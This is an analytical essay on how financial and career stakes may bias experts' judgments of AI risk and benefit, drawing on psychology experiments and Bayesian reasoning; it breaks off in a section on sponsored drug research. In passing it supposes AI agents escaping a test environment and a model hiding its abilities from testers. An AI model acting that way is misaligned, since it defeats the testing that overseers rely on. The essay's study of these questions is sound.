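# Empirical indicators of motivated reasoning in judgments of AI risk and benefit

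## What motivated reasoning is and why both sides of the AI debate are accused of it

People engage in motivated reasoning when they reach a conclusion partly because they want it to be true, while believing they are judging fairly. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly in everyday matters such as health, exam results and sport. In the debate over AI, people on each side now accuse the other of it, or of something close to it.

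In the autumn of 2026, commentators linked both warnings about AI and dismissals of those warnings to commercial interests. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, one of the companies that develop the most capable AI models, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and said this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that warnings from Coxon and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, help to sell the product, "intentional or not", because a machine that could wipe out civilization should be able to handle office email. Around the same time, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that the people saying otherwise must have "ulterior reasons". Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for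 ulterior reasons’*, reported those remarks and noted that Nvidia's chips power much of the industry's expansion. Two weeks later, Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, wrote that rapid AI development helps Nvidia sell more chips.

Serazio's phrase "intentional or not" leaves open whether the people warning about AI know they are advertising. The difference matters a good deal, and psychology has fairly precise terms for it.

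### Kunda's account

In the standard treatment, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the social psychologist Ziva Kunda defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and distinguished two kinds. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal, the kind both sides of the AI debate are accused of having, want a particular answer. People who expect to justify a judgment to others, and have no preferred conclusion, tend to consider more alternatives and rely less on first impressions. People with a preferred conclusion search their memory for support, find some, and do not notice that the same memory could also have supported the opposite view. Kunda called the result an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from earlier researchers.

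Kunda argues that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. In one experiment, participants read a detailed description of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. Those who had reason to dislike its conclusion listed fewer strengths in its methods, but they still rated the stronger parts of the method above the weaker ones. If the need for a plausible justification limits motivated reasoning, then motives should affect judgments most where the evidence is thin and experts can argue either way. The evidence is especially thin for forecasts about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

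Kunda also had to answer an objection that had nearly discredited the field in the 1970s, that apparent motivated reasoning might only reflect people's prior beliefs. For example, smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less convincing than nonsmokers did, but this could have been either wishful thinking or an existing belief that smoking was fairly safe. To separate the two explanations, Kunda used an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when the article called the risks serious. Men, who presumably held much the same prior beliefs about caffeine, showed no such gap. The extra doubt therefore appeared only when readers had something to lose. The design is imperfect because Kunda did not randomly assign the women's caffeine consumption, but studies of AI judgments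 could use the same approach, holding the evidence and background beliefs steady while varying the reader's stake.

The objection has since returned in a Bayesian form, which treats reasoning as the updating of probabilities. On this view, it is sensible to look harder at a finding that contradicts a large body of earlier evidence. Jettinghoff (2025), in *Believe What You Will*, ran experiments to challenge this reading and found that people also treat weak material, such as an anecdote or one non-expert's opinion, as evidence when it favors what they want to believe. Caution about surprising claims does not explain that. Jettinghoff also found that many people openly approve of letting moral goals shape their factual beliefs, which suggests that the illusion of objectivity is less essential than Kunda thought. Even participants who prized impartiality gave anecdotes extra weight once they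 had a moral motive. Many people who argue about AI believe that lives depend on who wins the argument, so they may be biased even without a financial stake in AI.

Trying to be objective does little to prevent motivated reasoning. Kunda cites work in which telling people to be objective did not reduce their bias in favor of studies with welcome results, but asking them how they would have judged the same study with the opposite result removed it.

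### What looks like motivated reasoning but is something else

Lying is the simplest alternative to motivated reasoning. A lab head who privately put the risk of catastrophe at one in a million but told legislators it was 10% would be lying, with no fault in their reasoning. Lying is a form of strategic communication, which means saying what serves one's interest whether or not one believes it. Huang's charge is of this kind. Hong reported that Huang thinks the people issuing warnings want relief from existing laws, though Huang also said he did not know their motives. To prove such a charge, an accuser would need evidence of a private estimate that differs from the public one.

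Some behavior counts against the accusation. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) points to people who gave up or risked money to warn about AI. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, put about $2 million at risk by refusing to sign a promise not to criticize the company. Their financial incentives favored staying quiet, so this is decent evidence that they meant what they said. It is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because motivated reasoners also mean what they say.

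Honest error is hard to tell apart from motivated reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI, spent most of a long career paying little attention to AI's dangers. Bengio (2023), in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, calls this "wrong and short-sighted" and explains that the results had seemed very far from human abilities. That is a common mistake about how fast a technology will advance. But Bengio also told TIME how hard it is, psychologically, to realize that work one thought was good for humanity "may actually be catastrophic". A researcher who finds a thought that painful has a reason to avoid it. Both error and avoidance may have contributed, but Bengio's testimony does not show how much each did.

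Selection means that people who already hold a view join, or stay in, a job that suits it, while influence means that a job, shareholding or grant changes their view. Amodei is an example of selection, at least in part. Alexander cites a 62-page record of a conversation from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligent machines, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. A stake in Anthropic therefore cannot have caused his worry, though it could have strengthened or weakened it since.

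That leaves ordinary disagreement over evidence. Bengio asks how generally rational colleagues with shared humanist values can differ so sharply about AI. Of the three winners of that Turing Award, he and Geoffrey Hinton warn of catastrophe, while Yann LeCun is not worried. Such a split can arise without bias. Suppose one researcher starts out believing that the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and another that it is 20%. Both read that AI agents have broken out of a test environment, and both think such an event is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by four. The first goes from 1:99 to 4:99, or about 4%, and the second goes from 1:4 to even odds, or 50%. Both reasoned correctly from the same news, yet the gap between them grew from 19 percentage points to 46. A wide or even growing gap between two camps is therefore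 weak evidence about anyone's motives.

### Four possible distortions

A biased judge of AI can err about its risks or its benefits, and in either direction.

The people accused of understating risk are mostly those who sell AI or the equipment for it. Nvidia's CEO, Huang, is the obvious target. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents*, describes a summit at which Huang both called for safety testing and projected that chip sales would double. Alexander treats LeCun similarly, mentioning together that he runs a $3 billion AI company and that he feels no alarm. The labs are open to a version of the charge too. Coxon accuses them of "gambling with our lives", which they would presumably not do if they took their own warnings seriously. However, a financial stake in AI does not always favor understating risk. Hong notes that a shift toward securing systems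 against rogue AI agents would also raise demand for Nvidia's chips.

Critics accuse lab leaders, their staff and some former staff of overstating risk. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that extinction talk presents the insiders' own work as supremely important and distracts from harm that AI already does. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that such talk wins press coverage and impresses investors. Alexander says the most popular suspected motive is shutting out competitors, since governments may license only a few large companies if the technology is too dangerous for most hands. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, offers some support for the idea that doom does not hurt business, finding that investors, if anything, take the prospect of doom as good news.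 But a warning can benefit a company without being insincere or even biased. Kirsten Korosec, an editor at TechCrunch, acknowledged in a discussion retold in 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) that many of the researchers and executives may be truly worried, and that the story of doom may suit their companies anyway.

Critics accuse much the same people of overstating benefits. In a video tied to Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026, Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, collected the replies. The medical researcher Eric Topol, an optimist about AI in health, called the goal impossible in ten years. Dave Ricks, who runs the drugmaker Eli Lilly, thought it unlikely because biology remains largely unmapped and human trials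 take so long. Huffington (2026), in *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype*, had already called such predictions overblown. Marcus compares Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, who was convicted of fraud over her blood-testing company, Theranos. But Holmes misled investors about what a device could already do, which anyone with access to the laboratory could have checked, while Amodei made a forecast, which can be wildly overconfident without being a lie.

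Amodei is thus accused of exaggerating both the dangers and the benefits of AI. The two accusations are compatible, because someone whose shares gain value when AI looks powerful has a reason to exaggerate both. A test that records only how worried people are would miss exaggeration of the benefits.

Almost nobody makes the fourth charge, that someone understates AI's benefits out of self-interest. Huang comes closest, when he told Axios that the United States could hurt itself by becoming too fearful of the technology. But workers whose jobs AI threatens, firms whose products it might replace, and critics whose audiences come to them for skepticism could all plausibly have this motive.

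### The groups, and what their probabilities mean

Five groups recur in the evidence. Lab employees draw salaries from AI companies and often own equity in them, so they gain when the industry does well. Academics who publish on AI have smaller and more mixed stakes, such as grants, the standing of their field and perhaps a future job at a lab. Safety researchers study how to keep AI systems under control, and their funding and status depend on other people taking the danger seriously. Forecasting tournaments recruit from all three groups and call the recruits domain experts, meaning they were chosen for their knowledge of the subject rather than their forecasting record. Superforecasters have top records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. They usually have no career in AI, but they do have a reputation for accuracy to protect. Members of the public know the least about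 AI systems and mostly have no professional stake in them, but they may fear for their jobs or hold AI shares through a pension.

The groups overlap because some safety researchers work inside labs and some professors start companies. Alexander counts Hinton among the experts with no tie to a major AI company, and in the same passage mentions that Hinton quit Google in 2023 to warn about AI.

Researchers commonly ask these groups for a probability of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at 10% or more. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, objects that such round numbers come with no evidence. According to 凤凰网, another TechCrunch editor, Anthony Ha, makes a gentler version of this objection,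 saying that the figure is a subjective probability not backed by any calculation that others could check.

Ha's description is right, but it is a weaker criticism than it sounds. A probability of 10% means the speaker is about as confident as they would be of drawing the one black ball from a bag that also holds nine white ones. It expresses confidence because nobody can count past worlds that built advanced AI and see how many survived. Such estimates can still be well or poorly calibrated. If a well-calibrated forecaster says 10% on a hundred separate questions, about ten of the events should happen. This check doesn't work for extinction itself, because nobody would be alive to score the forecast.

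Two people may also be answering different questions. Huang's zero was for 2030, Hubinger's 10% was for the next ten years, and the researcher Paul Christiano's "50/50" was for the period shortly after AI reaches human level, whenever that is. Dina (2026) observes in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that the labs themselves never use zero. Huang was probably speaking loosely, but if he meant zero literally, no evidence could ever change his mind, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by.

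Motives can also affect how people interpret a probability once they have estimated it. Reviewing studies of wishful prediction, Kunda suggested that people may agree that an event has a 60% chance and still read this as "slightly likely" or "somewhat likely", depending on what they hope for. Similarly, two people could both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and one could call that negligible while the other calls it intolerable. A survey that collects only percentages would not record their disagreement.

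### Why it matters who is judging

Kunda thought that motivated illusions do little harm, and may even be good for people's mental health, until someone acts on them. The 1990 paper gives the example of a person who plays down the early signs of skin cancer and may die of it. In that case, the person who makes the mistake is the one harmed. With AI, the company that builds a model generally also runs most of the tests on it, judges whether the results are acceptable, and earns the revenue if it releases the model, but most of the people a misjudgment would harm are outside the company. Too much caution can also harm people, such as patients who wait longer for a treatment that AI could have helped to find. In the United States these decisions rest largely with the companies, and Hong reports that President Trump has rejected calls for more regulation, arguing that existing law can handle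 the problem.

Outsiders can rarely check the judgments because they do not have the unreleased models or the full test records, and few could interpret them. Instead, they ask what the speaker stands to gain. This is easier to find out, but it does not show on its own whether the judgment is correct, since a person with a large stake in an answer can still be right.

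## Deciding in advance what would count as evidence of bias

Almost everyone who makes claims about AI risk has something to gain from them, so anyone who looks for a motive will find one. In 2023, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, where concern about AI is common, argued about a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues. Its superforecasters gave AI a far lower chance of causing human extinction than its domain experts did. One commenter in the thread, *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, explained the gap by saying that AI safety workers have a "giant financial and status incentive" to inflate the danger and that people who overestimate it are more likely to enter the field.

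Other users reversed both claims. If worry draws people into safety research, then forecasters who came to think the risk was above 1% may have left to do that research, leaving the less worried ones to forecast. And if safety workers profit from high estimates, AI developers profit from low ones. The commenter who made this second point called the explanation from motives a bad one because it is "so easy to vary". Anyone can reverse its direction, or replace AI with nuclear war or climate change, without changing the rest of the argument. This commenter still thought that motivated reasoning might explain part of the gap, but wanted further evidence.

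The thread also contained explanations that don't involve motives. Among the domain experts, 42% had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the tournament may have attracted experts who were already worried. Participants also saw a list of earlier estimates, mostly around 5%, and the experts may have stayed closer to that number than the superforecasters did.

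A motive explains very little if the accuser could as easily have found one for the opposite view. To avoid this, the accuser has to say beforehand what a biased person would do that an unbiased person would not. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the same forum, grants that the experts who warn of catastrophe are sincere and attributes their views to "a general foreboding about the future coupled with motivated reasoning". Foreboding can be tested, because people who have it should also give high risk estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. If the worried experts give ordinary estimates for those, foreboding is the wrong explanation. Testing for motivated reasoning requires someone to say first what the experts want to be true and which experts want it most.

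### Four explanations and what each predicts

Suppose a survey finds that lab employees rate the risk of catastrophe lower than academics do. Influence could explain this, if salaries and equity changed the employees' minds. So could selection, if people who were never worried took the jobs. The employees might privately agree with the academics but understate the risk as strategic communication. Or they might have better information, having worked with models that outsiders have not seen. The survey result fits all four explanations, but each implies different further evidence.

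| Explanation | When the low estimate appears | What the person says in private | What happens when the stake ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | After the person acquires the stake | The same as in public | The estimate drifts back up, perhaps slowly |
| Selection | Before the person acquires the stake | The same as in public | The estimate stays where it was |
| Strategic communication | In public statements only, once they start to pay | A higher estimate than in public | Public statements move toward the private view |
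| Better information | After the person sees evidence that outsiders lack | The same as in public | The estimate stays, and outsiders come to share it once the evidence is out |

The same table, with "low" and "high" swapped, works for a safety researcher whose grants depend on the danger being real. A person can also fit two rows at once. For example, someone might join a lab because they were not worried, then become even less worried after owning its shares for a few years.

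Influence and better information are the hardest pair to separate, because a new employee starts earning a salary and gains access to unreleased models in the same week. If the employee's estimate of AI risk then falls, either could be responsible. An equity grant to someone who already works at the lab is more useful to study, since it changes their financial stake without changing their access. But the grant may come with a promotion that brings new access, so the best comparison is with colleagues who were promoted without receiving equity.

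Whether insiders are motivated or better informed should also affect whose estimates change when inside evidence becomes public. If motivated reasoning depends on a plausible justification, as Kunda argued, motivated insiders should move their estimates toward those of outsiders as the evidence becomes clearer. Outsiders should instead move toward the insiders' estimates if the insiders were simply better informed.

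The accuser must also say in advance which way they expect the bias to push. A financial stake in AI could lead someone to play the risk down or play it up, as the charges against Huang and Amodei show. Either theory is defensible, but an accuser who applies the first to calm employees and the second to alarmed ones has no consistent account of how equity affects judgment.

### How much an observation should count

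Some observations fit bias well but fit its absence almost as well. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, an observer starts with a 30% probability that a stake has biased a lab employee's view of the risk downward, which is odds of 3 to 7. The observer then learns that the employee calls the risk low. The employee would say this with probability 0.8 if the stake had biased their view and 0.6 if it had not, since plenty of people without that bias also think the risk is low. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, which raises the odds to 4 to 7 and the probability of bias to only about 36%.

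Now suppose the observer learns instead that the employee's view shifted downward soon after an equity grant, while the views of comparable colleagues did not. This is less likely than the first observation even if the stake did influence the employee's view, so it gets a probability of 0.4 in that case and only 0.05 otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 8, the odds become 24 to 7, and the probability of bias rises from 30% to about 77%. Critics of the labs mostly cite observations of the first kind, such as an executive playing down the danger, which can hardly persuade anyone who was not already convinced.

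The second observation is strong evidence mainly because the probability that an unbiased employee would show the same pattern is set at only 0.05. If one in five would show it, the likelihood ratio would fall to 2 and the probability of bias would reach only 46%. An investigator can estimate this figure by counting how often views shift over a similar period among colleagues who received no grant. The two observations also overlap, because someone whose view has just moved downward is more likely to call the risk low, so multiplying the two ratios would count part of the evidence twice.

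A good test must also be able to count in the accused's favor. If the observer checks and finds no such shift, the ratio is 0.6/0.95, and the probability of bias falls from 30% to about 21%. Likewise, if calling the risk low is evidence of bias, then not calling it low must be evidence against bias. In this example, that ratio is 0.2/0.4, which lowers the probability from 30% to about 18%. An accuser who would have seen bias in either answer has in effect set the ratio at 1, so their estimate should stay at 30% whatever the employee says.

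### The problem of prior beliefs

These calculations assume that an observer can tell what an unbiased person would do, and psychologists disagree about how often that is possible. In one common experiment, everyone reads about the same research methods, but some people see a result they like and others see one they dislike. Researchers have often inferred motivated reasoning when people rate the methods as worse because they dislike the result. Another common design keeps the information the same and varies which party endorses it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that both designs often fail, because changing the conclusion or the endorser changes both the reader's motivation and how well the material fits with what the reader already believes.

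A second invented example shows how large this effect can be. After years of testing, a lab employee is 95% sure that a certain kind of model is safe. A new study of such models is equally likely to be sound, in which case it gets the right answer, or worthless, in which case its result is a coin flip. By Bayes' rule, the employee should be about 66% confident that the study is sound if it finds the models safe, but only about 9% confident if it finds them dangerous. The employee's trust in the study depends heavily on its result, even though the methods are the same either way and the employee has no preference about the answer. For a safety researcher who began 95% sure that the models were dangerous, these two figures would be reversed, and each person would probably accuse the other of bias.

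The core of this objection is that an observer who knows what someone believed before and after reading the evidence still cannot say whether they updated correctly, unless the observer also knows how likely that person thought the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) traces the objection back at least to Jonathan Koehler's 1993 work on scientists. James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised it again in 2019 about research on climate opinion, and Andrew Little has since set it out formally.

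The objection also weakens one reply to it, Jettinghoff's finding that people count even anecdotes as evidence when it suits them. In the example above, a welcome result raised the employee's trust in the study from 50% to 66%. Someone with a strong prior belief has some reason to trust any source more when it agrees with them, so a preference for welcome anecdotes does not prove motivated reasoning either.

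### Designs that escape the problem

One way to test for bias is to give people evidence for which the correct response is known. In *Bayesian or biased?*, researchers gave Americans noisy but informative signals about political questions, measured their beliefs before and after, and compared the results with what an unbiased Bayesian would have concluded. But people tend to respond too weakly to all evidence, which can hide a modest effect of motive. This may be why earlier studies of this type disagree about whether people learn more from good news than from bad.

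Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this problem by giving people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on topics such as crime and climate change, each time giving a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying the true answer was above or below that number. The message came at random from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and participants had to judge which. Since they had called the two directions equally likely, neither message gave them any reason to trust its source more. In terms of the invented example, Thaler set everyone's prior belief at 50%, where a sound study is as likely to report one result as the other.

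Participants nevertheless thought that messages favoring their own party's position were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. The effect was clear on eight of the nine political topics, and trust in messages on neutral topics fell between trust in favorable and unfavorable political ones. Participants even trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true messages that corrected them. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants, and the main results held. The bias is moderate, and participants had only party loyalty at stake, but the design would transfer easily to AI. A researcher could ask lab employees and safety researchers to guess how often a certain model breaks its rules in testing, then tell them that the true rate is higher or lower than their guess. Employees who want the model to look safe should put more trust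 in "lower", and safety researchers who need it to look dangerous should put more trust in "higher".

Little and Nunnari think such messages are too artificial, and vary the order of ordinary information instead. A Bayesian should reach the same conclusion from the same facts in either order, because multiplying the odds by two likelihood ratios gives the same answer both ways. A motivated reasoner may not, because a motive can only distort how they read evidence that comes after it. In the first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered real ballot measures, and learned which party's politicians supported each one either before or after reading a reason for or against it. The order made no detectable difference. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to argue for or against a measure. When people learned their side before reading the information, those arguing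 for the measure were nearly 12% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against it, compared with about 7% when they learned their side afterward.

This suggests that arguing for a position may bias people more than belonging to a group does. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists are therefore more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. If that is right, the people most worth checking for bias in the AI debate are those who argue in public for a living, including lab executives and their critics.

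Little and Nunnari preregistered both experiments, filing their hypotheses in a dated public record before collecting the data. They predicted that people who knew their side early would remember helpful facts better, but the result was too weak to count as support. Two further tests suggested that people were processing the information selectively, but the researchers had thought of those tests afterward and labeled them only suggestive. Without the record, readers could not have told which tests were planned.

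Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that a valid test must manipulate the motive itself, and argues that nobody had yet done so cleanly. Some experiments try to do this by assigning financial stakes at random. No one can randomly assign equity in a real AI lab, so most investigators have to work from records. The best substitute for random assignment is then to compare the same people before and after their stake changes, because their initial beliefs are part of both measurements. Any colleagues used for comparison should have started with similar views, since people with different priors can reasonably respond differently to the same news.

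Nearly all of these designs would fail to detect motivated reasoning that affects only a person's starting belief. If the person then updates correctly on every new fact, they behave like an unbiased person who started with the same belief. Little and Nunnari consider this less worrying in the long run, because people who keep updating on the same evidence should eventually agree. That is less reassuring about AI catastrophe, where the most informative evidence might arrive too late to be useful.

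### What a proven motive licenses

Even if an investigator shows that equity has bent a lab employee's view, it doesn't follow that the employee is wrong and AI is more dangerous than they say. Philosophers call that inference the genetic fallacy, which *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) defines as arguing for a conclusion solely from its origin. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why the inference usually fails. The origin of a belief counts against its truth only if it tends to produce more false beliefs than true ones. A magic eight-ball is unreliable but doesn't meet that condition, because it answers half of all yes-or-no questions correctly. Wishful thinking is also unreliable, but Klement sees little reason to think that it meets the condition either.

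The same applies to admirable motives. Klement describes a politician who takes a position on gun control even though it costs her campaign donations. She deserves credit for courage, but her position may still be mistaken. Similarly, Coxon probably gave up equity, which suggests sincerity but does not make the warning correct.

A proven motive reduces the weight of a person's testimony. Klement points out that it is often reasonable to treat someone's belief as evidence, when the best explanation for the belief is that the facts caused it. If a lab's head of testing says that a model is safe, the natural explanation is that the tests went well. A proven motive provides a competing explanation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unbiased tester would say "safe" 90% of the time when the model is safe and 30% of the time when it is not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so an outsider who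 was 50% confident that the model was safe should move to 75%. If owning equity has biased the tester, the figures might be 95% and 80%, and the outsider should move only to about 54%. The tester's report that the model is safe then provides almost no reassurance, but it is still not evidence of danger. If the same biased tester said that the model was dangerous, however, the outsider should go from 50% to 80% confident that it was, because this tester would rarely say so about a safe model.

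An argument differs from testimony because anyone can check it without trusting the person who made it. Likewise, if a tester publishes a test and others can rerun it, any equity the tester holds no longer matters. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* first argues that forecasts of extinction should start from base rates, and then discusses what might have led so many experts astray. That is at least the right order, because the base-rate argument has to succeed by itself and the psychological explanation adds no support to it.

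Outsiders often have only testimony to judge by. They cannot rerun a test on a model that a lab has not released, and even a carefully reasoned safety case may depend on a premise, such as "our monitors would have caught this", that only employees can verify. A proven motive therefore matters more for AI than the textbook treatment of the fallacy suggests, but it does not justify dismissing the whole argument. A reader can separate the premises that outsiders can check from those that rest on an employee's word, and discount only the latter. The same approach applies to a safety researcher who reports alarming behavior in a model that nobody else has been able to examine.

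Outsiders who depend on testimony can also look for witnesses whose stakes differ. Ten employees with equity in the same lab may all share one bias, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent people. If a lab's engineers and its harshest critics both say that a safeguard failed, no single stake explains their agreement, and the most likely explanation is that it did fail.

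## Estimating how far stakes bend judgment, from experiments and other industries

A first estimate of how much a stake affects judgment has to come mostly from outside the AI industry. Economists and psychologists have run experiments with small stakes, such as a role in a mock lawsuit, which show cause and effect clearly. Researchers in medicine and finance have studied much larger stakes, closer to those in AI, but the people they studied had chosen their own jobs, which makes cause and effect harder to establish.

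### Taking a side at random

In the 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues built a mock lawsuit from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a crash. In each pair of students, one played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, guessed what a judge had awarded on the same evidence, and then tried to settle. A guess close to the judge's figure of $30,560 earned a bonus, and every delay in settling cost both sides money. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that, despite these incentives to be realistic, plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants' on average.

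*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 version of the experiment in which the researchers varied the order of events, as Little and Nunnari later did. Some of the 94 participants learned their side before reading the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. The two sides disagreed more when they knew their roles from the start. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) puts the effect on guesses about the judge at 0.93 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a repeat of the experiment, with results largely in line with the original but an effect of only 0.39 standard deviations.

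An AI version of the experiment would need a case file and a known answer. The file could contain the test results and safety case for a model that a lab released some years ago, and participants could guess how many serious incidents the model later caused. Some participants would learn whether they were to speak for the developer or its critics before reading the file, and the rest only after reading it.

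Being assigned a side can bias people's judgment even when they have no money at stake. *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a classroom exercise in which 391 law students were randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or act as justices in a mock Supreme Court hearing of a real insider-trading case. Most of the students had 30 minutes or less to read and 10 minutes to argue. Over 50% of those on the government's side then predicted that the government would win, compared with under 20% of those on the defendant's side, and the justices fell in between. Because the sides were assigned at random, differences in earlier beliefs cannot explain the gap. A reminder to answer as a "neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect.

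Spamann avoids calling this motivated reasoning. Other experiments have found that the bias continues after people give up the role and no longer have a motive for it. Perhaps people who start from one side build a coherent story around it and then find the story convincing. This makes it harder to test for motivated reasoning about AI by checking whether people's judgments change when their stake ends. If a former lab employee's estimate of risk stays low, that would normally suggest selection or better information, but the job could also have changed the person's view permanently.

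The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from competitive debating, where organizers assign sides at random and speakers have 15 minutes to prepare. Schwardmann and his coauthors surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Just before the speeches, they offered prizes for accurately judging facts related to the motion and predicting which side would win in the other rooms. Debaters arguing for a motion rated facts that favored it 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They also rated the motion's side 6 points more likely to win in the other rooms. Each gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Before the debate, the two sides barely differed in their donations to charities linked to the motion.

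These gaps were about as large after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, and most of the gap on factual questions remained the next day. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. The gap on factual questions was about 4 points among the more experienced debaters and 10 among the rest, but experience did not reduce debaters' overconfidence in their own side.

The effects were still much smaller than those in the laboratory. Schwardmann and colleagues calculated an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations across seven earlier experiments and 0.18 across their own three measures, about a fifth as much. They suggest that journals may favor large effects, and that laboratory researchers may choose topics that leave much room for bias.

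This design would be the easiest to repeat for AI. A tournament could set a motion on pausing the training of larger models, and the researchers would need only some checkable factual statements about AI. If lab employees and safety researchers took part, the results would show how easily such people persuade themselves, but not how much their jobs had already changed their views.

In these experiments, nobody earns money by acting on a convenient belief, as a lab does when it earns revenue from a release. Gao (2026), in *Motivated Beliefs about Others' Preferences*, plans to test this situation with 800 Americans. Some will act as employers, who earn 5 or 25 cents for every tedious task they assign to a worker and also predict how many tasks the worker is willing to do. Others will make the same prediction with nothing to gain. The stake is the only systematic difference between the groups,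 so it would be the likely explanation if employers predict that workers are willing to do more. In an AI version, some participants would earn a bonus for approving a model's release, and everyone would estimate the chance that it fails.

### Reducing the bias to measure it

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff also used the mock lawsuit to test a remedy on 98 business students. Half of the students read that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then had to list some weaknesses in theirs. In these pairs, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by $4,676 on average, and 4% of pairs failed to settle. In the other pairs, the average gap was $21,783 and 35% failed to settle. The researchers had earlier tried just telling people about the bias, but that did not help. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves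 were immune.

This resembles the remedy Kunda described, of asking people how they would have judged a study with the opposite result. It could also be used to measure bias. A researcher could ask a random half of lab employees and a random half of safety researchers to list the weaknesses in their own view of AI risk before giving a probability. If this brought the lab employees' and safety researchers' estimates closer together, one-sided thinking had probably kept them apart. But listing weaknesses might make anybody more moderate, biased or not, so the researcher would also need to test how far the exercise moves people without a stake.

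Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, asked 2,000 Americans for their opinions on political issues such as climate change, policing and taxes. For each issue, one group gave its opinion after learning a fact, for example that 19 of the past 20 years had been the hottest on record according to NASA. Another group read the same fact as a hypothetical and reported what its opinion would be if the fact were true. A control group gave its opinion without reading the fact.

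People who considered the hypothetical said they would change their minds meaningfully, but those who learned the real fact held opinions statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. The shortfall came mostly from facts that were unwelcome to the person's political side, as motivated reasoning predicts. The effect was statistically significant on only five of the nine issues. The design may also exaggerate it, because people in the hypothetical group considered three different values of each fact in turn, which could have encouraged them to vary their answers.

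Later in the survey, people in the hypothetical group learned the true fact. They mostly stood by the answer they had already given, but this consistency did not extend to a closely related question. A week later, some of the improvement on the first question had also worn off.

To apply this to AI, a researcher would ask lab employees and their critics how much their estimates would change if, for example, a new model hid its abilities from its testers, or three years passed without a serious incident. The researcher would then wait to see what happened and ask again. The questions would have to be very specific, because Lilley and Wheaton found that a commitment on one question hardly constrained people on the next. Otherwise, someone who had promised to become more worried about deception could concede that point without changing their estimate of catastrophe.

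### Sponsored research on drugs and tobacco

Medicine has the longest record of comparing people with a financial stake to people without one. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review of 75 papers, found that studies sponsored by the maker of a drug or device were 27% more likely than other studies to report favorable results and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favorable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

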